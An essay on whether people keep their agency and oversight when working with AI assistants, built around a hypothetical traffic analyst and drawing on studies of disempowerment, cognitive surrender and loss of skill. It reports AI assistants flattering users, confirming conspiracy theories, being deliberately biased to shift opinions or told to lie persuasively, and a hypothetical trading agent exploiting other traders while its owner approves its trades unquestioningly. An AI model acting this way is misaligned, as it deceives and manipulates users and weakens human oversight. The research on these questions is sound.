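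An interface can also strengthen the feeling without giving the person any more control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had people press a key to stop a moving circle and told them that on most trials it would stop regardless. Participants felt more responsible for the stop when the circle briefly flashed as they pressed the key. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of people's interactions with artificial agents, describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options. Eight continuations on a screen might therefore make Mara feel very much in charge, even if all eight put traffic delays first.

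### An AI that feels like oneself

If help that fits a person's intentions feels like her own doing, the actions of an AI trained on her past decisions might feel even more like her own. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, bases a hypothesis about oversight on this idea. It describes an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades look so much like her own that she approves them all. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts to exploit less informed traders. She may be able to see these trades, but they feel like her own competent strategy, so nothing prompts her to ask whether they are wrong.

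The draft's term for this state is "proxy agency", in which a person experiences an AI's actions as continuous with her own will. Its central prediction is that felt control should fall as a generic AI does more, whereas with a personalised AI it should rise or hold steady at first, peak when the AI suggests options or drafts an action that the user can veto, and then fall when the AI acts alone. At that peak, people should also be slowest to stop a harmful strategy, so if this is right, oversight would be weakest when people feel most in control.

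Nobody has yet tested these predictions, and some of them are imprecise. The draft allows that felt control might level off instead of falling if the AI's actions remain easy to understand. But it also states clearly that the predictions fail if personalisation makes no difference to how felt control changes with automation. The joystick experiment shows that felt control can rise without personalisation, perhaps because everyone had the same goal, so the same correction suited them all.

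An experiment on writing gives the hypothesis little support so far. In "The AI Ghostwriter Effect" (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had people produce short personal texts with a language model. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but matching the AI's text to their own style made no difference. They often didn't consider themselves the author of what the AI had written, yet they didn't credit the AI either. However, a model that imitates someone's style in a short message is very different from one that has spent several years learning how she makes decisions.

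A more direct test would use analysts like Mara. Researchers could give each analyst a draft that ranks delays above injuries, contrary to her known priorities. Half the drafts would match the analyst's own style and her habits on minor points, and the rest would be generic. If analysts with personalised drafts felt more like the author and missed the wrong ranking more often, that would support the hypothesis. If they noticed the ranking sooner because it stood out in an otherwise familiar text, personalisation would have helped oversight.

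### Opinions that change during the writing

People can also change their minds while they write and still feel that the opinion is their own. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that the experimenters had set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were roughly twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that view.

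Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about other public issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. The participants' attitudes also moved towards the AI's position. Most noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them, and a warning before or after the task did not remove the effect.

A change of opinion isn't by itself a loss of agency. If the assistant tells Mara that the diverted traffic would pass a school and she changes her mind, she is responding to a reason. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. Part of it may come from writing itself. Someone who has just written a paragraph in favour of a position, partly in her own words, may conclude that she believes it.

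These experiments measured attitudes soon after a single writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts or how it would build up over a year. The experimenters also deliberately biased the assistants. An ordinary assistant may have no consistent view about streets. If it does have one, Mara would have difficulty noticing its effect in BRAID, where she has no earlier opinion to compare with her current one.

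### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wanted to know how often an AI might leave people "situationally disempowered", which they define along three axes:

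- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgements are not authentic to her values
- her actions do not fit her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. Or she might keep her facts and values but, for lack of time, submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express them.

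Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about her illness. The doctor could disempower the patient, but whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interest.

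One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each axis. At the moderate level for value judgements, for example, a person regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong. At the severe level, she systematically leaves moral judgement to it. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

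| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, compared with under 1 per cent on software development. In Anthropic's summary, the figure for legal and government matters, the category closest to Mara's work, was about 3 per cent.

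The AI seldom had to pressure people. When it distorted their beliefs, it most often did so by flattering them and agreeing with what they already suspected, and less often by making things up. When people asked for value judgements, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, it gave firm verdicts. It also shaped their actions by writing complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives. People usually accepted these answers with little resistance, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged.

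### Approval and regret

In some conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the potential had been realised. These signs concerned beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048 per cent) and actions in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018 per cent). Some people had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them continued to believe the theories. Others had sent a partner, former partner or relative messages that the AI drafted, and regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

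The researchers found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. This matters here because, of the axes studied, this one comes closest to replacing a person's own weighing of what is important. But the method could easily miss such cases. It relied on people returning to the same conversation and revealing what had happened, and someone whose values have shifted may not know it.

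Regret is also an imperfect sign that someone didn't act on her own values. Suppose someone sends an honest message that the AI helped her write, and the recipient blocks her. Because she is hurt, she may say the message wasn't really her, even though it expressed exactly what she valued when she sent it. Another person may be content with a message that misrepresented her if it got the result she wanted. Mara could misjudge her recommendation in the same two ways, depending on how the council received it.

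People's approval of these conversations is an even less reliable sign that they kept their agency. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential on any of the three axes received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but stayed above average when people had come to hold false beliefs and perhaps acted on them. So people seem to give these conversations low ratings mainly after they have recognised the problem themselves.

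This could affect how developers train assistants, since they often reward the replies people prefer. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. They then scored the replies with a preference model, a program trained to rate answers as people would. Selecting the highest-scoring replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, so on these prompts the standard training signal neither strongly encouraged such replies nor did much to prevent them.

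In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models may have changed, more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI.

The rates are rough. Over 95 per cent of the automatic ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The study covers one company's assistant, and conversations were analysed separately, so it can't show how a person's judgement changes over months. It therefore gives good evidence that people sometimes hand value-laden decisions to an AI, but much weaker evidence about how often they lose anything by doing so.

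### Why deference and lost skill need not disempower

Sharma and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI, like deferring to a person, is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept someone else's authority, without necessarily being disempowered. An analyst who follows an AI's traffic forecasts after checking them may act on her values more accurately than before.

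They take a similar view of lost skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. Losing a skill disempowers a person only when she needs it to see her situation accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it. By this standard, forgetting how to read crash records could disempower Mara.

This account is about what happens to a person, while agency as defined here is a capacity, so someone can lose agency without counting as disempowered. Suppose Mara gradually loses the ability to rank injuries against delays, but the AI happens to rank them as she would have. Her beliefs are accurate and the recommendation fits her values, so she isn't disempowered by the three axes. Yet she could no longer correct the AI if its ranking changed.

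The mismatch also works the other way. A person can reason carefully from her own values while relying on a false traffic forecast. She is disempowered on the first axis, but her own reasons and values still determine what she recommends. Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that situational disempowerment isn't the same as diminished agency. They contrast their view with the philosopher Carina Prunkl's, which separates authenticity, or pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. Sharma and colleagues add a third element, seeing the world accurately.

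### Whether endorsement on reflection can decide

The axis for value judgements depends on what makes a judgement authentic. A natural test, close to Frankfurt's account of endorsement, is whether the person would stand by the judgement after thinking it over. This works well when someone sends an AI-drafted message and immediately feels that it wasn't hers, but less well if the AI has also changed the values she uses when she reflects. After a year with an assistant that always ranks delays first, Mara may have come to care more about delays. When she asks herself whether the ranking is right, she will judge it by that new concern and answer yes.

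Judging her by her earlier values doesn't solve this, because people also change their values for good reasons. If she looked up last year's notes, saw that injuries came first, and treated any difference as the AI's doing, she could wrongly dismiss a change she had good reason to make. By this standard, Callard's aspirant, who is working towards a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, would be inauthentic whenever she made progress. Sharma and colleagues also regard values as something each person has to discover for herself, so her old notes can't be the final authority.

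The philosopher John Christman suggested asking whether a person would reject a value if she understood how she came to have it. Suppose Mara learns that her assistant puts delays first because most of the transport reports in its training data do. If she decides that this is no reason to care about delays, the ranking isn't authentically hers. But perhaps she has since met nurses who are late for their shifts because of the traffic, and she would care about delays whatever the assistant put first. Then she can keep the ranking, even though the AI first suggested it.

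This is a better test, but Mara can apply it only if someone can tell her what influenced her, and often nobody can. The experiments on biased writing assistants suggest that knowing about an influence may not be enough to undo it. The AI may also have affected how she judges the history. If she has come to trust the AI, she might think it was reasonable to learn her priorities from it.

One person's reflection can't fully escape this problem, but comparing people can reveal some of what she would miss. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group of analysts an assistant that leans towards injuries and the other half one that leans towards delays. After a year, they tell everyone about the lean, take the assistants away for a month and ask which ranking the analysts endorse. If 70 per cent of the first group put injuries first but only 40 per cent of the second group do, the ranking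 endorsed on reflection depends on the assistant received for at least 30 per cent of analysts.

The result wouldn't identify those analysts or prove that they had lost agency. Two human mentors with different priorities might produce just as large a gap. The researchers could measure that gap too, and then have everyone work through the best case for the opposite ranking. If the difference between the groups shrank, the analysts would be using reflection to correct what the assistants had taught them. If it stayed at 30 points, an analyst's sincere "yes, this is what I value" would give the council little evidence of where the value came from.

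## Whether people still judge for themselves, with the AI and without it

Because an analyst's sincere account of her values may reveal little about where they came from, some researchers have tested what people do instead of asking them. In some tests, they give people an AI that is sometimes wrong and check whether people notice. In others, they take the AI away to see what people can still do alone.

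If Mara rejects a false crash figure that someone planted in a draft, her own judgement affected the result on that occasion. If she accepts it, she may have thought about it and missed the mistake, or not thought about it at all. A test without the AI shows whether she still has an ability, but not whether she uses it when the AI is there. An analyst might still be able to read crash records well but no longer bother to when the AI is there. Another might be unable to write a good recommendation but still recognise a bad one, as many editors can with novels.

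### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still reasons about the whole. Their three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total.

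Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot on each question as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

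In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Another 238 people, who could consult the chatbot, got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate (about 25 points more than the people working alone) and 31.5 per cent right when it was faulty (about 14 points less). They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

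The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot replaced someone's judgement. Its wrong answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy with a faulty chatbot, 14.3 points overall, is a better guide. If the chatbot made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, it caused a net loss of about 27 right answers per 100 questions where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

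In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows the accuracy of people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| Condition | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% |
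| 30 seconds per question | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% |

People working alone with a 30-second limit got only about a third of the questions right, so an accurate chatbot was very useful to them. With a faulty one, they got almost none right. Reward and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. People also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. They could evidently still judge for themselves, and did so more when they had a reason to. But the experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped.

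Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2 per cent of the cases in which people consulted a faulty chatbot as surrender. They infer surrender from the answer alone, so they also count people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and mistakenly found it convincing. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to, which suggests that both willingness and ability to check played a part.

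### Saying "I don't know"

Epistemic agency includes suspending judgement, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, through five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used would nearly always invent an answer.

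In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the model. In a replication, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the rate fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people declined 41 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent with it. When no money was involved, the figures were 32 and 2 per cent. People also consulted the model less often when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI affects people's willingness, rather than their ability, to withhold an answer.

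Advice gives people a reason to answer, so answering more often isn't in itself a failure of judgement. Under these payment terms, someone who thinks the model has a probability p of being right can expect to earn 10 × (2p − 1) cents by following it. At 70 per cent, that is 4 cents, compared with nothing for declining. Many participants may therefore have acted sensibly on a mistaken belief about the model's accuracy on films.

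Without money at stake, people working alone gave the right answer 27.5 per cent of the time, and people with AI only 9.2 per cent. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the model led some of them to abandon right answers they knew or could have worked out. In one experiment, the researchers also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

An agent told to write a recommendation will normally write one no matter how weak the evidence is, so Mara would have to decide for herself whether the evidence was too weak.

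### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to stop trusting a bad assistant after a few mistakes. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie.

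In the third of their four experiments, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student felt almost certain about. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation. Of these, 67 per cent gave up their right answer in the fifth conversation if the model had been right in the first four, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38 per cent and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

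The students used some judgement about what they read. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, on questions they felt sure about, the model changed their minds 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, it made no clear difference whether the model argued for the truth. This is a good reason for Mara to reach a view before she asks the AI, as she does in CONSULT. In BRAID, she has no settled view for a false argument to contradict.

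The model was also much more persuasive in conversation than when it only stated an answer, so its arguments had an effect. In the fourth experiment, students followed human advisers 65 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the model, so the problem isn't entirely due to AI. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to deceive anyone, and five short conversations with psychology students are very different from a year in a transport office. But feedback is often missing in such an office too. Mara may wait a year to learn whether a traffic forecast was right, and she may never get feedback on whether she gave the traders' losses too much weight.

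### Whether following the AI is reasonable

Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 traffic questions correctly and Mara alone answers 70. If she can't tell which five of the AI's answers are wrong, she does best by following all of them. If an experimenter plants an error and she accepts it, she is still following a good policy. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time and Marcoccia and colleagues' model was nearly always wrong, but the participants had probably used much more reliable chatbots before.

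The researchers accept much of this. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. But the students who had just seen a model make four mistakes in a row had little reason to think it was reliable, and it still persuaded a fifth of them to give up an answer they had been almost certain of.

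How much Mara should check depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely a check is to catch the mistake, and how much time a missed mistake wastes. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check catches half of its mistakes, and a missed one wastes 40 hours of work, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. If the AI is wrong half the time, the same check saves an average of ten hours. So behaviour that looks reckless in these experiments could be quite reasonable with a better AI.

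A better experiment would give experienced analysts an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, and let them learn this from feedback over several weeks. The researchers would then plant some errors that contradict information the analysts already had, such as a crash total that doesn't match the attached records, and others that the analysts couldn't detect from the file. Analysts who defer sensibly should accept the undetectable errors but catch many of the others, at least when checking is quick and the stakes are high. Analysts who have surrendered their judgment should accept both kinds about equally often.

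The researchers could also plant recommendations that conflict with the analysts' stated priorities. The AI's good record on traffic forecasts gives Mara no reason to adopt its ranking of injuries and delays, so its reliability wouldn't justify accepting the ranking as readily as the forecasts. The experiments on wrong advice described here all used questions with a factually correct answer, so they don't test this kind of judgement.

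### Taking the AI away

Most of the experiments that remove the AI involve people who are still learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one. A learner who does badly without AI may have failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. According to the US broadcaster KTVZ, they randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot, with an AI tutor, or with neither. Each of the four 90-minute practice sessions covered a different topic and was followed by a test. The standard chatbot, based on GPT-4, raised grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent. On the tests without AI, its users scored 17 per cent lower than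 pupils who had never had it.

Part of this harm may have come from bad answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most pupils simply asked the chatbot for the solution, and the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils would copy fewer wrong methods, but they would also have even less reason to work anything out.

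Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers, most of them junior, a programming task that required a code library they had never used. They let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant that could write the code. All the developers then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was small, and because the quiz came straight after the task, it can't show what the developers would have known a month later.

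Other studies have looked at longer periods. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods. Fan also cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on problems that AI could answer after ChatGPT was released. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

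There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

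Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI. Randomised trials suggested that the AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this.

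A poor score without AI can also come from giving up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved results on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Once the AI was removed, the participants who had used it did worse than those who had never had it and were more likely to abandon a problem. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, some of them could recover quickly once they got used to working alone, and a second test after a week of practice would show whether they had.

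### Help that people could do without afterwards

The effect of AI help on learning depends heavily on the form it takes. Bastani and colleagues' AI tutor used the same model as the standard chatbot, but with instructions to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it drew on teachers' input and was designed to guide pupils with hints instead of giving them the answer. The tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent, and its users then did about as well without AI as pupils who had never had it.

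Some AI help has left people better off. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain was still there a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, participants practised giving their own empathetic responses to others while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile.

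Doctors may benefit from training with AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection later did better than conventionally trained ones in examinations they carried out independently. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so a few talented trainees could explain the result.

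In these studies, people who asked the AI for explanations usually did better than people who asked it for solutions. Kuhn and colleagues report that 61 per cent of those with AI in Liu's trials used it mainly to get solutions, and their own performance declined. Another 27 per cent, who used it for hints and clarification, had started at the same level, but their own performance improved. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while four who let the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent.

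These people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway. Evidence from outside the laboratory has the same weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) identifies a style of practice among competitive programmers that is consistent with AI use. According to Fan's summary, this style predicted smaller gains in skill when the AI seemed to replace practice, but not when it seemed to complement it.

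But holding back help doesn't always work. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students given specific directions were much more likely to revise their work than students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often couldn't turn a general question into an improvement. A new analyst might learn more from "you haven't counted the cyclists" than from "what might you have missed?"

Another approach is for the AI to advise on some decisions and leave the rest to the person. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal-finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI advised on only some decisions than when it advised on all of them. Other participants tended to accept less. The researchers think that experts find it tiring to compare every recommendation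 with their own view. Accepting more advice doesn't necessarily mean that the experts judged more for themselves, and because all of the advice was sound, the experiment can't show whether either group would have rejected bad advice.

### Which skills a person can afford to lose

As Sharma and colleagues argue, losing a skill does not always disempower people. But it reduces a person's agency when working with an AI if she needed that skill to tell the AI what to aim for, notice its mistakes, or take the decision back from it.

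Mara can safely forget how to do long division if she has a calculator, knows which numbers to enter, and can estimate the answer. If the records show 48 crashes in six years and the calculator shows 80 a year, she should realise that she typed an extra zero.

Losing the ability to find one's way without a phone matters more for some people than for others. A resident who has lost it still chooses where to go, and the worst result is usually that she arrives late. But Mara has to judge forecasts of where drivers will go when a street closes, so losing it makes her less able to check the AI. If she has followed a phone around the city for ten years, she may not know that drivers use a certain lane as a short cut, and then she won't question a forecast that leaves it out.

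Weighing residents' interests is a different case because it is much of what the council wants her to decide. She can check one calculator against another, but she has no instrument for working out how much of a trader's income is worth giving up to make a crossing safer. If she couldn't weigh these interests herself, she could ask the agent to do it, but she couldn't tell whether it had done it well. She could also return the question to the council, but only if she recognised that there were interests to weigh.

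By this standard, the gap Shen and Tamkin found in explaining errors is more worrying than a gap in remembering commands would have been, because people who supervise an AI programmer need to understand its mistakes. The loss of persistence in Liu's trials could matter even more, because someone who gives up after a few minutes without help is likely to give up too when checking a forecast, reading a difficult letter or trying to work out what she thinks.

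People can't always give up one skill and keep another. Mara may learn what residents care about by reading their 300 letters, even though this looks like clerical work because an agent could summarise them. If she stops reading them, she may become worse at weighing residents' interests, which she never decided to delegate.

None of the experiments that took the AI away tested this kind of weighing, partly because there is no correct answer to score. Researchers could still test whether analysts respond to reasons by randomly assigning some to work with an AI for a year and others to work without one, then giving everyone two files to assess alone. The files would have the same traffic counts and crash records but different letters. In one, the traders would write that they could easily move their deliveries to the early morning, and in the other that they would have to close. An analyst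 who makes the same recommendation both times should be able to explain why the difference doesn't matter. If she can't, she may have stopped weighing the traders' interests, even if her recommendation looks sensible.

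## Whether the human still changes the result

Testing Mara on files she assesses alone can show whether she still weighs the traders' interests. If the council also wants to know whether this affects the recommendation it receives when she works with an AI, it can replace her and see whether the recommendation changes.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the council keeps the AI, the file and the instructions the same, swaps the person, and measures how much the result changes. It then keeps the person and swaps the AI. If swapping the person changes the result more, the person had more influence over it than the AI did.

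Suppose Mara and a colleague, Tomas, each assess the same street with two different AIs, and every recommendation includes a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it supports closing the street.

| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 80 | 70 |
| Tomas | 30 | 20 |

Replacing Mara with Tomas lowers the score by 50 points with either AI. Replacing AI 1 with AI 2 lowers it by 10 points for either person. The human effect is therefore 50 and the AI effect is 10. Two analysts in another city, Ines and Paul, get very different results.

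| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60 | 25 |
| Paul | 55 | 20 |

Here the human effect is 5 and the AI effect is 35. If both councils close any street that scores above 50, the decision depends on which analyst gets the file in Mara's city and on which AI the office bought in the other city.

Real results would be less tidy. Mara and Tomas might give scores of 80 and 30 with AI 1 but 50 each with AI 2. An average human effect of 25 would hide the fact that the score with AI 2 is the same whichever of them uses it, so it is better to report the effect for each AI separately. The council should also run each pairing several times. If Mara and AI 1 give scores ten points apart on Monday and Tuesday, a ten-point difference between the AIs may just be random variation.

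Counting the bits a person supplies or measuring her empowerment doesn't show whether a particular conclusion depended on her. The swap test does this better, but it can miss a person who would have intervened if needed. For example, Ines and Paul might both reject any draft that ignored the school on the diversion route. If neither AI writes such a draft, swapping Ines and Paul changes very little, even though either would have stopped a bad closure. To detect this, the council could plant a draft that leaves out the school and compare their responses with those of someone who signs everything.

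The result also depends on which people or AIs are swapped. If Tomas had the same values and knowledge as Mara, swapping them would change nothing, even if each had decided the whole matter. Similarly, if two AIs both put traffic delays first, the AI effect may be close to zero even though that shared priority determines the decision on every street.

A large human effect doesn't prove that a person's reasons produced it, since Mara and Tomas might get different drafts only because one of them types longer questions. It would help to make a narrower swap that keeps Mara but changes one thing she cares about or knows, and see whether the score changes too.

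Judging displacement also requires comparing with the past, so the analysts should assess some files without AI. Suppose Ines and Paul differ by 40 points when they work alone and by 5 when they work with AI 1. If they had disagreed only because neither knew where the traffic would go, and the AI told them, they have both responded to a reason. But if they disagreed about how much injuries matter compared with delays, and still do, the AI has probably displaced them both.

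### Teams compared with the better partner

Experiments on human-AI teams usually test a simpler question, whether the team performs better than the person alone. Some also test the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined such experiments in a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents search the literature and extract results from the papers, then repeat the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI.

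Vaccaro and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.35, so on average there was no synergy. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, had found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

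Teams' shortfall against the better partner is evidence that people still change results. In experiments where the AI was better, teams would have matched it if people had copied it. Where the person was better, the AI's influence made the team perform worse. Part of the shortfall may also be an artefact, because comparing teams with whichever partner scored higher favours a partner that happened to be lucky.

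A performance gain is even weaker evidence about agency. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone, as we would expect if people mostly accepted its answers. Teams that split the task between the person and the AI also had larger gains and came closer to synergy. But these comparisons are exploratory, and the results varied enormously between experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

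*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how little people can add when an AI is much better than they are. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered the same questions separately. For each question, software then chose the people's answer or the AI's, based on how confident each had been. On 952 test questions, people got 49.9 per cent right by majority vote and the AI got 68.9 per cent. Combining their answers raised this to 69.3 per cent, or about four more questions. The study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a gain this small, so the gain could easily be luck.

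People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so software that always chose correctly between them could have got nearly 78 per cent right. The software couldn't identify those questions because the AI's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong. On the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers. This clearly helped people when the AI's own answer was right, but not reliably when it was wrong. Experts working with a current model might do better or worse, since both would be stronger.

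Suppose Mara and an AI answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions together, and she can change the result only by overruling the AI. If the AI is wrong 50 times and she corrects 20 of those mistakes, she can wrongly overrule it up to 19 times and the team will still do better than the AI alone. If the AI is wrong only 10 times and she corrects the same proportion, which is 4, she can wrongly overrule it at most 3 times on the 990 questions it got right.

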